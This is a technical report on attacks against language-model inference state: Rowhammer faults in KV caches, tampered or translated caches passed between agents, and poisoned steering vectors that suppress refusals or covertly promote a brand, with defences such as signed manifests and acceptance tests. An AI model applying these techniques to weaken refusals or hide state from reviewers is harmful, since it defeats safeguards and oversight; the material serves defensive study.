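The researchers made this test easier by using a privileged system module to put the table in a vulnerable part of memory and by pausing the engine during the attack. Without the module, they placed the table there in 36 of 302 attempts. The test ran on a desktop computer, with vLLM on the main processor and the table in ordinary memory. Recent versions of vLLM keep the table for most models on the graphics processor, where nobody has shown the complete attack. On a server that has been busy for a while, the attacker can no longer reliably predict which block holds a particular person's text, so the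 fault may hit someone else's request or have no useful effect.

vLLM's developers, who had turned down the checksum, confirmed BlockJack as a vulnerability in September 2026. They and the developers of Sonar, a related engine, wrote patches that keep a second record of which blocks the scheduler assigned to each request. The engine compares the table with this record before every use and rejects any mismatch. Both patches stopped all the faults the researchers tried. The check slows the engine down, but the paper gives no figure for this.

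If groups of tenants do not trust one another, operators can also run a separate copy of the engine for each group. Each copy has its own blocks, so a wrong entry cannot lead to another group's data. Operators then lose the savings from sharing the cache and processing the groups' requests together.

### Which graphics processors are vulnerable

Researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated Rowhammer on an NVIDIA graphics processor in July 2025. That first attack, on the A6000, produced about 16 bit flips per gigabyte of memory. NVIDIA responded that the risk "varies based on DRAM device, platform, design specification, and system settings", The Hacker News (2025) reported.

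A year later, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presented a stronger attack by members of the same group, which produced about 114,000 bit flips per gigabyte on the same model of card. Across that card and the A4000, A4500 and A5000, the rate ranged from about 73,000 to 378,000 flips per gigabyte. These are workstation cards with GDDR6 memory, but cloud companies also rent them out.

The evidence for server cards is more reassuring, but thin. The attack caused no flips on NVIDIA's A10, L4, L40 or A30, which are common in servers, but the researchers tested only one gigabyte of memory on each card, using attack patterns they had developed for other cards. They say the cards may be immune or may need a more sophisticated attack. Their list does not include the A100, the H100 or the newer Blackwell server cards that run many of the largest models.

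### What error-correcting memory changes

Error-correcting memory, or ECC, stores extra bits that let the hardware detect and repair damage. On the cards in the GPUThor study, each 16-byte group, enough for eight BF16 numbers, appears to have its own check byte. The last column counts the multiple flips that Lin and colleagues found with ECC turned off, in the parts of the four cards they tested.

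| Flipped bits in one group | What ECC does | Effect on a cached block | Groups found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Corrects the error | None | Very many |
| Two | Detects the error but cannot correct it | The card stops | 387 |
| Three | May miss the error or "correct" it wrongly | The model may read wrong numbers | 2 |

ECC therefore blocks the single-bit flips studied in CacheTrap and by Yamamoto and Matsuura. It turns most of the remaining attacks into crashes, which an operator will notice. On an A6000 with ECC on, Lin and colleagues caused about one uncorrectable error an hour. Each error ended every program on the card, which was then unusable until someone reset it. They estimate that such an attack could keep a cloud server down for about 5.5 hours a day. ECC also takes 6.25 per cent of the memory and can slow the card by up to 10 per cent.

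ECC is not a complete defence. On the same A6000, Lin and colleagues used the rare errors that ECC could not repair to gain full control of the host computer from an ordinary program, after about four days of preparation. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* says the attack works on all four cards with ECC on, but the study shows this only for the A6000. The other three were rented, and the provider did not let customers turn ECC on.

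According to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, newer Hopper and Blackwell cards with error correction built into the memory chips switch it on automatically. Server cards from the A100 onwards can also confine an uncorrectable error to the program that triggered it, so one tenant's attack need not crash other tenants' programs. Neither feature rules out silent errors of three or more bits.

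Operators can watch the card's count of corrected errors, since a sudden rise may mean an attack. Lin and colleagues warn that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and that errors ECC misses leave no record. After their study came out in August 2026, OSG (2026), a consortium that shares research computing, told its members that a driver update alone would not solve the problem. It advised them to confirm that ECC and the IOMMU, which limits the main memory a graphics processor can reach, are active, starting with shared GDDR6 systems and any system where users can run their own programs.

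### Who else runs programs on the machine

In all the physical experiments, the attacker ran a program on the victim's hardware. A customer who only sends prompts to a model cannot do this, and none of these studies caused a bit flip through prompts. "Tenant" can therefore mean either a customer who shares the model or someone who rents time on the same graphics processor to run their own code. Only the second kind of tenant can attempt Rowhammer, however many customers share the model.

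Single-tenant hardware removes the threat from other tenants. If the engine keeps its block table in main memory, the operator needs exclusive use of the whole machine, not just the graphics processor, because BlockJack attacked main memory in its physical test. Dedicated hardware does not prevent accidental bit flips, and it does not help if an attacker already has a program running on it, as in the A6000 takeover.

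vLLM's decision to leave out the checksum is reasonable for a service that runs only its own software on server cards with ECC. A checksum is more justified on rented GDDR6 cards, especially where the provider leaves ECC off, but an operator in that position would do better to move to other hardware first.

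## Checking internal state passed between agents

Checksums and access limits protect cached state that a serving system keeps for its own use. In a multi-agent system, several agents divide a task, each a language model with its own instructions and often its own tools. Agents normally exchange text, but researchers have built systems in which one agent sends another its KV cache as the message.

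### Why agents would exchange caches

When agents communicate by text, the sender writes its message one token at a time and the receiver then processes it. Passing the cache skips both steps. *Agent Primitives* (2026) describes the simplest version, in which both agents run the same model. At each layer, the software joins the sender's cached keys and values to those of the receiver's own instructions and renumbers the positions to form one sequence. The receiver then continues as if it had processed the sender's context itself.

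Passing caches between agents instead of text can save a lot of time. *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) reports early tests in which compressed caches were 8.5 times as fast as text messages. With *AVP*, an open-source package for passing caches, a debugging task took 7.6 seconds instead of 22.8. But each hand-off from a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 390 megabytes, compared with a few kilobytes for a text message.

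It is less clear that caches improve the answers. In the benchmarks published with *AVP*, a Qwen model solved 67 per cent of programming tasks with caches and 53 per cent with text, but a small Llama model did slightly better at maths with text. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested whether the receiver uses the content of the cache by swapping in the cache from a different question. When only the sender knew a necessary fact, Qwen3-8B answered every question correctly with the right cache. With the wrong one, it gave the other question's answer about 64 per cent of the time. So a receiver can act on state from an unrelated task.

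Swapping in another question's cache made almost no difference on standard benchmarks, which the receiver could solve alone. On a set of medical questions, the swap lowered the score by only 0.4 points, while filling the cache with zeros lowered it by 14.7. The receiver needed a well-formed cache for those questions, but not that particular message. An operator should run this swap test first, because there is no reason to accept an unreadable channel that carries nothing useful.

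### What the log leaves out

A log can record that one agent sent another 390 megabytes of internal state, and can even store the numbers, but a reviewer cannot read them. Some of the state may never have existed as text, because in several designs the sender does its intermediate reasoning by feeding its activations back into the model instead of writing tokens, and the cache includes those steps.

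Agents in commercial use mostly exchange text. *Full-Stack Optimizations for Agentic Inference with Dynamo* (Dhanani and Kosec, 2026) describes coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex, which resend the full conversation with each of hundreds of calls. The server reuses its cache between calls. In one session of 42 calls, it read 891,000 tokens from the cache and wrote 76,000. These products therefore already avoid much of the repeated work, and the text remains a complete record of what the client sent.

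Passing caches as messages is still mainly done in research, though anyone can install the software. *AVP* works only with models that the operator hosts, because cloud interfaces do not expose the cache. In November 2026, *Latent-in-the-Middle* (Baser, Jain and colleagues, 2026) noted that a hosted service for caches translated between models was starting to appear. The security studies below used open models and benchmark data, not deployed products.

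### Tampering inside a team of agents

*When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, June 2026) tested a team of agents with four roles. A planner set out what evidence the question needed. Several specialists each read part of the evidence, wrote a short visible statement and passed on their full cache. A verifier could read the statements and reject a specialist, and a coordinator gave the final answer. The main tests used Qwen3-4B and 65 questions from HiddenBench, a benchmark in which no specialist sees all the clues.

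Without an attack, the team answered 22 questions correctly with caches and 15 with text. That difference could be chance, but on 7,405 questions from HotPotQA, the team scored 45 per cent with caches and 24 per cent with text. The comparison favours caches somewhat, since a cache held everything the specialist had read, while the text version passed on only the short statement. Still, a single model that received all the HiddenBench clues as text got only 18 right.

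The attacker then controlled one specialist per question. The size check in the last column compares the magnitude of each specialist's cached keys with the others' and rejects any outlier.

| What the specialist did | Correct answers out of 65 | Caught by the size check |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing wrong | 21 | No false alarms |
| Argued for a false answer | 15 | Not tested |
| Replaced part of its cache with random numbers | 0 | 65 |
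| Greatly enlarged part of its cache | 0 | 65 |
| Reversed the sign of part of its cache | 23 | Not tested |
| Used white-box access to optimise a change of normal size | 5 | 0 |

The verifier helped little because it saw only the specialists' statements. When specialists argued for false answers, it rejected 33 of the 65 dishonest statements and also rejected 89 honest ones. When the statement looked plausible but the cache was corrupt, the team got 9 or 10 questions right even with the verifier's filtering.

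The size check restored accuracy after the crude attacks, but it mostly catches changes that do damage because of their size. Random numbers of normal size did no harm, while the optimised change did harm and passed the check every time. A trained detector caught none of the 65 cases when the attacker had prepared for it, and the team did slightly worse than it would have by discarding a specialist at random. The optimised attack requires the coordinator's weights and a new calculation for each question, as changes prepared for a neighbouring question did much less damage.

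These tests are small, so differences of a few questions are weak evidence. The text-only team even scored higher under each attack than without one.

### What the receiver verifies

Brito and Baquero conclude that the dependable protection is to authenticate the cache in transit, as an operator would for an encrypted cache in storage. Each cache travels with a manifest, a short description protected by a keyed tag:

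$$t = \mathrm{MAC}_k\big(\text{sender},\ \text{session},\ \text{model},\ H(v),\ s,\ H(c)\big)$$

Here *k* is the secret key, *v* is the visible statement, *s* describes the shape and number format of the cache, *c* is the cache itself, and *H* is the SHA-256 hash. A receiver can check them in this order before it loads anything:

1. Recompute the tag from the manifest and compare it with *t*.
2. Hash the cache that arrived and compare the result with *H(c)*.
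3. Hash the visible statement in the log and compare it with *H(v)*, so that nobody can pair a genuine cache with a different statement.
4. Confirm that this sender should be contributing to this session.
5. Confirm that the model and format match the receiver's own.

The model entry should identify the exact weights, not just the model's name. *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (2026) examined three connectors that link vLLM to a shared cache store. All three built their lookup keys from the tokens and left out the version of the weights, any adapter (a small add-on that changes the model) and the sharing rules. State computed with old weights could then match a request to a model with new weights.

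A session identifier does not stop someone from resending an earlier cache within the same session, so a long-running team of agents also needs message numbers. If all agents share the same key, any of them can impersonate another. Separate keys for each sender, or digital signatures, prevent this.

In the tests, the check accepted all 774 honest caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. Any correct authentication code should do the same, so this is evidence that the implementation works, not a new security result. The original runs had not saved the full caches, so the replay used recorded descriptions of them. Separate tests on actual cache data confirmed that the check rejects a change to a single number.

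The coordinator also needs a rule for what to do after a rejection. On HiddenBench, it gave 22 correct answers when it dropped the specialist and 12 when it used only the specialist's visible statement. On 100 HotPotQA questions, the two rules led to 45 and 46 correct answers, compared with 16 when the coordinator used the optimised malicious cache.

### Translating state between different models

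A cache normally works only in the model that computed it. To pass one to a different model, software has to translate it. Heo, Shafipour and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families*, built such a translator at NVIDIA. They ran the same web texts through both models and fitted a matrix *W* that turns the sender's keys or values *X* into the receiver's own, *Y*:

$$\min_W\ \lVert XW - Y\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$$

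The first term measures the error and the second keeps the entries of *W* small. Translation was 2.7 to 25 times as fast as processing the text again. In four of the six model pairs, the receiver kept 73 to 98 per cent of its normal accuracy, but in the other two it kept less than half.

The formula does not include refusals, and it treats all numerical errors alike, though some matter far more than others. Heo and colleagues themselves found that the fit of the translated numbers did not predict how much accuracy the receiver kept.

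Baser and colleagues measured the effect on safety in 24 settings, covering three model families, four kinds of translator and two text datasets for fitting the translators. They sent ordinary harmful requests, without an attack or any change to the sender. In 13 settings, the receiver answered significantly more of these requests than when it read them as text, by up to 24.6 percentage points. In seven of those 13, it also answered significantly more than the sender did on its own, so the sender's weaker refusals do not fully explain the increase.

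The shift can also make answers safer, as it did in four Llama settings, but only two of those gains remained when the model picked its words partly at random. General damage does not explain the harmful answers, since translators that reduced accuracy more did not cause more of them. An operator therefore has to test each combination of sender, translator and receiver.

The results were worse with an attacker. When the sender was a publicly available version with its refusal training removed, harmful answers rose by 16 to 45 points across all 24 settings. The receiver kept most of its general abilities, so a routine capability test would probably not have revealed the problem.

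Translation also weakened protection against prompt injection. Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained to ignore instructions planted in documents, followed 0.4 per cent of them on one benchmark when it read the documents itself. When a smaller model read the documents and passed on a translated cache, Meta-SecAlign-8B followed up to 44.2 per cent. Better translation would probably not solve this, because the rate was still 31.9 per cent when the undefended version of the same model read the documents and passed on its cache untranslated. The training works largely by changing how the model reads untrusted text, so it protects less when a different model does the reading.

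### Repairing translated state

As a first defence, Baser and colleagues added 500 conversations with refusals to the text used to fit the translator. With a tampered Qwen sender, this cut harmful answers from 51.6 to about 32 per cent, still above the receiver's normal rate of 20.5 per cent. The translator still reproduced the sender's decision to comply.

The second, an existing method called VReparo, moves the translated values towards the ones the receiver would have computed. It removed much of the harm that translation caused without any tampering, but failed when the sender had been tampered with. With one Llama translator, it also cut the score on a maths test from 42.8 to 5.6 per cent.

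Their own method, HandoffGuard, is a small network on the receiver's side that corrects every translated key and value except those at the start of the text. They trained it with both normal and tampered senders to make the receiver give the same reply it would have given after reading the text. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the receiver answered when the sender had been tampered with.

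| Sender and receiver | Receiver reads the text | Translated state | With HandoffGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3, 8B to 14B | 25.0 | 57.1 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3, 14B to 32B | 18.8 | 60.4 | 23.3 |
| Llama 3, 3B to 8B | 30.0 | 51.7 | 26.7 |

The correction adds a delay equal to 3.6 to 8.2 per cent of the time the receiver would need to process a long prompt itself, and it did not noticeably increase refusals of safe requests. A stricter version cut the rate of harmful answers to 9 to 16 per cent, but with it Llama refused 14 per cent of safe prompts, about twice the normal rate.

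These results are good but cover a narrow case, because the tampered senders in the test were the same ones used in training. The standard version lowered the success rate of prompt injection from 29.6 to 10.0 per cent, but it did so by refusing more requests outright, so a planted instruction could still stop the agent from doing its job. An attacker who knew the guard's weights and retrained the sender against it got harmful answers to 73 to 88 per cent of requests, even against the stricter version. An operator who uses HandoffGuard therefore has to keep its weights private and still control who may send state.

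### Keeping private inputs out of shared state

A genuine cache from an honest sender can still reveal private information. An agent can leave a patient's name out of a written message, but its cache covers everything it has read. In *LCGuard*, Asif, Amiri and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder to recover agents' private inputs from the caches they shared. It succeeded 87.1 per cent of the time in a chain of four Qwen3-4B agents.

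LCGuard transforms the cache before the sender shares it. Training alternates between training the decoder to recover private inputs and training the transformation to prevent that recovery while keeping the information the task needs. In the same test, recovery fell to 21.6 per cent, and task accuracy fell only from 72 to 71 per cent. Adding noise instead left recovery at 33.2 per cent and cut accuracy to 42 per cent. Training agents to keep private information out of their text hardly helped, because the decoder used the caches rather than the text.

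Protecting all the agents together worked better than protecting each one separately, since a decoder can combine traces from several caches. But about a fifth of the attempts still succeeded, and a stronger decoder might do better. The results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model deserve less weight because its recovery and helpfulness scores each match across two benchmarks to three decimal places, which looks like a copying error. Asif and colleagues leave teams of different models to future work.

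LCGuard does not detect tampering. An operator who wants both protections should compute the authentication tag after the transformation, so that the tag covers the numbers that are sent.

### When the signature is valid and the state is bad

As with signed reasoning, a valid tag shows who sent the state and that nobody has changed it, but not that it is harmless. An agent that has read a malicious web page will still sign its cache correctly, and the cache will pass all the receiver's checks.

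| What happened | Does the manifest check fail? |
|---|---|
| Someone altered the cache after the sender signed it | Yes |
| Someone reused a cache from another session | Yes |
| The sender read malicious text | No |
| An attacker took over the sender or stole its key | No |
| Someone replaced the sender's model but kept its name in the manifest | No |
| Translation changed the receiver's refusals | No |

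The most damaging attacks in the team experiment belong to the second group. The attacker controlled the specialist, which could have signed its own corrupt cache. Brito and Baquero say the recovery they report applies only when an attacker substitutes the cache after an honest specialist has sent it. They used the earlier malicious caches only as stand-ins for that case.

Attestation can reveal a replaced model if it also covers the weights, but not what the model has read since it started.

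### Choosing how agents hand over work

The receiver could process the source text itself instead of trusting the sender's cache. Its own refusals and its training against prompt injection would then apply, but it would have to do the work that passing the cache was meant to save. In *Budgeted Cache Repair for Cross-Context KV-Cache Reuse*, Kang and Yoo (2026) restored normal accuracy on maths problems by recomputing part of the cache, but this approach would still leave some of the old state in place. If the sender also reasoned without writing tokens, the receiver would have no text for those steps and would have to repeat the sender's whole computation to check them.

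| Hand-off | Main protection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | People and filters can read the message, and the receiver processes it itself | The sender can still lie or pass on malicious text |
| Recomputation from the source text | The receiver uses none of the sender's internal state | Loses most of the time saved |
| Signed state | Detects changes and substitutions after signing | Accepts anything a compromised sender signs |
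| Restricted senders | Fewer agents can supply bad state | A trusted agent can still read something malicious |

Text is the best default for messages between agents, and the receiver should authenticate it too when it crosses a network. The survey *Beyond tokens* (2026) recommends passing internal state only when the agents are closely linked, text is the system's largest use of resources, and people can interpret the channel well enough to debug it. Current systems that pass whole caches do not meet the third condition.

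An operator who needs the speed of passing internal state should sign that state and restrict which agents can send it. All the agents should run the same weights under the operator's control, and agents that read web pages, emails or customers' files should report in text. The operator should also keep the text each sender read, so that an investigator can recompute a suspicious cache. Even then, a coordinator that acts on state nobody can read should not be able to approve a payment or change a production system on its own.

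## Vetting steering vectors before use

Attackers and hardware faults can alter a model's activations, and operators also alter them on purpose, for example to make the model use a certain format or refuse fewer harmless requests. Operators do this with a steering vector, a list of numbers that the software adds to the activations as the model runs. The weights and the prompt stay the same, so neither a hash of the weights nor a log of the conversation reveals the change.

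### How steering works

To make a vector, an operator usually writes pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether they ask for bullet points. The software records the model's activations at one layer for each prompt and subtracts one average from the other:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(x_i^+) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(x_i^-)$$

Here *x*⁺ and *x*⁻ are the prompts with and without the feature, *N* is the number of pairs, and *h* stands for the activations. When the model answers a request, the software adds the vector at the chosen layer:

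$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the model the other way.

Suppose a model had only two activations, one that tracked bullet points and one that tracked refusal. With *h* = (2, 4), *v* = (3, −1) and α = 2, adding α*v* to *h* gives (8, 2). The model uses more bullet points, but its tendency to refuse has halved, which nobody intended. A real model has thousands of activations and no single one stands for refusal, so an operator can't spot the −1 by reading the vector.

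Many operators will download a vector instead of making one. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) points out that llama.cpp, a popular program for running open models, loads a downloaded vector with a single setting, and that people already share ready-made vectors for well-known models. *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined eight steering tools and found that none checked a signature or hash, and that four could run code hidden in the file while loading it. An operator should therefore vet a downloaded vector as carefully as downloaded code.

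### Ordinary vectors that weaken refusals

A vector can do harm even if everyone involved is honest. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (February 2026) tested two vectors that a developer might want. One made models more willing to help, and the other made them answer in JSON, a structured data format. Both worked as intended. On Gemma-7B, the helpfulness vector cut refusals of harmless requests from 18 to 1 per cent, and the JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON answers from 69 to 81 per cent.

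The researchers then sent three small open models 400 harmful requests. With the helpfulness vector, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to 38.5 per cent of them, up from 2 per cent. This is not very surprising, since a vector that suppresses refusals is likely to suppress some warranted ones. With the JSON vector, harmful answers from Llama-2-7B rose from 0 to 11.5 per cent, which is more troubling because a data format has nothing to do with safety.

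Jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals, also worked better on the steered model. One automated method succeeded against Llama-2-7B 77 per cent of the time without steering, 89 per cent with the JSON vector and 95 per cent with the helpfulness vector. Two other methods also improved, but the researchers tested those on only 50 requests, so the JSON vector's increase from 10 to 14 per cent with one of them means two more harmful answers.

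Xiong and colleagues trace the effect to the first few tokens of the answer, where steering changed the model's probabilities most. A model that doesn't begin with an apology tends to go on to answer.

Testing a steered model on plainly harmful requests can miss safety problems, though it would have caught these cases. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) used five steering methods to make models of up to 8 billion parameters refuse fewer harmless questions. The steered models largely kept their general abilities and still refused plainly harmful requests, but they became substantially easier to jailbreak, even with methods designed to preserve proper refusals. In a separate test, steering models to rely more on the documents they were given also made them easier to mislead with irrelevant ones.

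A steering vector's name is a poor guide to its side effects. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (March 2026), Li, Fastowski and colleagues steered six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters towards various traits and tried two simple jailbreaks on them. Depending on the trait, the jailbreaks' success rate rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50. A "self-awareness" vector weakened refusals, while one for opposing LGBTQ rights strengthened them, including refusals of harmless requests.

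A steering vector's direction predicted its effect on jailbreaks better than its name did. Earlier research had found a refusal direction, a pattern that makes a model refuse when software adds it to the model's activations. Vectors that pointed against this direction made jailbreaks easier. For one of the jailbreaks, overlap with the refusal direction explained at least 85 per cent of the variation between vectors in five models, but almost none in the smallest model.

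A vector that points strongly against refusal deserves suspicion, but one with little overlap with the refusal direction still needs testing. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) found no relationship between overlap and refusal in three models when they tested ordinary and borderline prompts instead of jailbreaks.

Ong and colleagues also looked beyond refusals, scoring 67 behaviours from conciseness to admitting uncertainty. Each vector significantly changed between 22 and 33 other behaviours on average. Many of these changes were slight, typically 0.2 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale.

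### Poisoned example texts

Someone can also cause such side effects deliberately. In a June 2026 study, Aidakhmetov and colleagues assume an attacker who has full access to an open model and makes small changes to the wording of example texts, so that the vector computed from them does its advertised job but also suppresses refusals. The attacker then publishes the texts, the vector, a recommended strength and proof that the vector came from those texts. A careful user checks these by recomputing the vector, reading the texts and trying the vector on ordinary requests.

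The researchers tested this on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with vectors for four harmless purposes, such as answering in Spanish or in lower case. With the poisoned vectors, the models gave harmful answers to 20 to 55 per cent of harmful requests, 19 to 51 points more than with clean vectors. On ordinary requests, the advertised effect changed by at most 11 points, and the largest changes were improvements.

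All three of the user's checks can therefore pass. Recomputing the vector gives an exact match because the problem is in the texts. Reading the texts helps little, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged only 17 of the 960 poisoned texts when the researchers had it audit them, though it flagged all 128 openly harmful prompts included as a control.

The researchers demonstrated this attack on small models in a laboratory and did not test whether a dataset poisoned for one model also works on another. Operators can avoid the attack by writing their own texts, which they could do in an afternoon because each vector in the study needed only 20 pairs. The resulting vectors could still have the accidental side effects.

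Other vectors come from comparing a model with a further-trained version of itself. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3.5-27B with a version trained to write insecure code. Adding the resulting vector to the original model led to harmful answers in all 16 categories tested, most of them unrelated to programming. The prompts used to compute the vector were ordinary programming requests, and the insecure code appeared only in the training data. Inspecting the prompts would not have revealed the problem, so the operator also has to vet the further-trained model.

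A package can also contain more than a vector. Yan and colleagues built one with a small component that chose between two vectors depending on the request. The package strengthened refusals of harmful requests and promoted a chosen brand in answers to neutral consumer questions. On Llama-3.1-8B, mentions of Coca-Cola rose from 27 to 98 per cent of those answers, while refusals of harmful requests rose from 84 to 98 per cent. The package would therefore have looked like an improvement on a safety test. Yan and colleagues also claim that a runtime defence cut the attack's success by 80 per cent, but they report no experiment to support this.

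### The dispute over repair

If a vector weakens refusals because it points against the refusal direction, an operator can try removing that part:

$$v' = v - (v \cdot r)\,r$$

Here *r* is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. In the toy example, *r* is (0, 1) and *v* · *r* is −1, so the repaired vector is (3, 0). Steering now gives (8, 4), which keeps the bullet points and leaves refusal unchanged.

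Aidakhmetov and colleagues found that this repair removed an average of 82 per cent of the extra harmful answers caused by poisoning, with little effect on the vector's advertised purpose. They also tested an attacker who kept the overlap small to avoid detection. Under a strict limit, the attacker achieved only 3 per cent of the original increase in harmful answers, though they tested this with just one model and one purpose.

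Li and colleagues found that the same repair worked much less well on ordinary vectors, shrinking the average change in attack success by only 15 to 25 per cent in all but the smallest model. The poisoned vectors were built to point against refusal, so removing that component undid most of the damage, whereas ordinary vectors seem to weaken refusals in other ways too. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on several directions, and that later layers may recreate the component the operator removed.

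Li and Kasneci (August 2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, instead learned which direction to remove. Their method searches for the direction whose removal best restores refusals, while trying to preserve the vector's intended effect and avoid new refusals of harmless requests. The table gives the average attack success rate in per cent across three steered traits and seven kinds of harmful prompt, six of them jailbreaks.

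| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Original vector | 35.0 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

Removing the standard refusal direction reversed 13, 45 and 15 per cent of the increase in the three models. Removing the learned direction brought the rate below its unsteered level in both Qwen models and close to that level in Llama. Removing it also worked against three jailbreak methods not used in the search. The repaired vectors kept about 88 per cent of their intended effect on Qwen2.5-14B and all of it on the other two models.

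The repair works less well for some combinations of trait and prompt than it does on average. In the worst one, Llama's attack success rate was still 8.3 per cent after the repair, compared with 4.7 per cent without steering. Removing more directions isn't clearly better. In one test on Qwen2.5-7B, removing two directions lowered attack success a little further but reduced the intended effect by more than half.

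On this evidence, the learned direction is the better repair for an ordinary vector. Li and Kasneci did not test it on poisoned vectors, and an operator who suspects poisoning should discard the vector rather than repair it. A repaired vector is a new component and needs its own tests.

### An acceptance test

The operator should first establish where the vector came from. The record should list who made the vector, the exact model, the example texts, the layer, the recommended strength and a hash of the file. The file should contain only numbers, in a format that cannot run code.

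Next, the operator should rebuild the vector from inspected texts and models, or preferably from texts written in-house. If the rebuilt vector matches the original, that does not show that the original is harmless, just as a valid signature does not show that a cache's contents are harmless.

Safety tests provide the most important evidence. Xiong and colleagues recommend testing the model with and without the vector, and again whenever the vector, layer or strength changes. The test has to use the strength planned for deployment, because a test at a much higher strength could make a vector look safer than it is. Cao and colleagues found that harmful answers increased with strength only up to a point, after which the output began to degrade.

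The test prompts should include plainly harmful requests, the same requests with jailbreaks, and harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Without the harmless requests, a model can score well on safety by refusing almost everything. In one test, Li and Kasneci dropped the two constraints on their search, and attack success fell slightly below the unsteered rate, but false refusals rose by 50 points. If the deployment uses retrieved documents, the test should include misleading documents.

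The number of prompts limits what the operator can conclude. If a steered model gives no harmful answers in *n* independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95 per cent confidence, which is 3 per cent after 100 trials and 0.75 per cent after 400. A hundred prompts are enough to detect a jump from 2 to 38 per cent, but not to rule out a rate of 1 per cent.

The steered and unsteered runs also need separate caches. Aidakhmetov and colleagues applied their vectors only while the model read the prompt, and the answers still changed because the effect remained in the cached state. If the unsteered run reused that state, it would be steered too, and the comparison would be invalid. A live server that steers only some requests needs the same separation.

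Finally, the operator has to control who can change the vector after approval. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes IBM's plug-in for vLLM, in which a configuration file sets the vector, layers and strength, and an individual request can override all three. Changes to that file need the same approval as changes to a system prompt, and a proxy should strip the override from outside requests. The server should log the vector's hash, layers and strength with every answer.

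### What the test can miss

A test can detect only the kinds of harm it was designed to detect. The brand promotion that Yan and colleagues built would pass every refusal test, so an operator whose model recommends products should also compare its recommendations with and without the vector. A method from Ong and colleagues can help somewhat in choosing what else to check. It used only unsteered output to predict whether steering would strengthen or weaken a behaviour. For the side effects it ranked strongest, it was right 68 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common direction.

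The test also provides little evidence about jailbreaks that nobody tried, or about a vector that causes problems only on a rare subject. Two vectors that each pass alone may interfere with each other when the operator uses them together, so the test has to cover the combination. A new version of the model requires a new test, even if the old vector still seems to work.

Some problems will appear only in use, so the operator should keep the unsteered configuration tested and ready. Switching a vector off is much quicker than retraining a model, but it is a workable fix only if the service can run acceptably without the vector.

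## Testing whether a model can notice or resist altered activations

Access limits, authentication tags and acceptance tests all work outside the model. If they fail, only the model still processes the altered activations, so it might serve as a last safeguard by reporting the change or answering correctly despite it. Researchers have tested both ideas, mostly with steering vectors.

### Asking the model

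In the basic experiment, researchers add the vector for a known concept, such as "bread", to the model's activations in some trials and add nothing in others. In every trial, they ask the model whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. The detection rate is the share of altered trials in which the model reports an injected thought, and the false-alarm rate is the share of unaltered trials in which it does. Both rates are needed because a model that always answered "yes" would have a detection rate of 100%.

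*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports 2025 tests of whether nine of Anthropic's Claude models could notice a concept injected into their activations. To succeed, a model had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, and then name the concept correctly. The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, succeeded in about 20 per cent of altered trials, and only at the most favourable layer and strength. The nine models raised no false alarms in 100 trials, but by the 3/*n* rule for safety tests, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3 per cent.

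The prompt in these tests explained that someone might inject a thought. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection. A deployed model would also lack the explanation unless the operator added it to every request.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (March 2026), which Lindsey co-wrote, looked for the cause in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. In tests with 500 concepts, the model detected 10.8 per cent of injections at one strength and about 39 per cent at twice that strength, without false alarms. The researchers found features, which they call gates, that push the answer towards "no" by default. An injected vector activates many other features, which suppress the gates and allow a "yes". When they returned the gates to their normal level in trials with an injection, detection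 fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent, which is good evidence that the gates affect detection.

The ability to detect altered activations comes from the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before that training, Gemma reported a change in about 40 per cent of trials, whether or not its activations had been altered. A trained vector that was always active raised the assistant's detection rate by 75 percentage points on new concepts, again without false alarms. Weakening the model's refusals also raised detection, but few operators could accept that.

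### Training a model to detect steering

In *Steering Awareness* (November 2025), Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained seven open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to report injected concepts, then tested them on 121 concepts that were not in the training data. They separately tested five of the models with vectors that pushed each model towards a particular wrong answer to a factual question. The table gives percentages before and after training.

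| Model | Injections detected | Steered into the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9 → 95.5 | 21.2 → 34.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0 → 90.8 | 14.1 → 39.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6 → 85.5 | 24.2 → 28.6 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0 → 50.0 | 33.0 → 45.6 |
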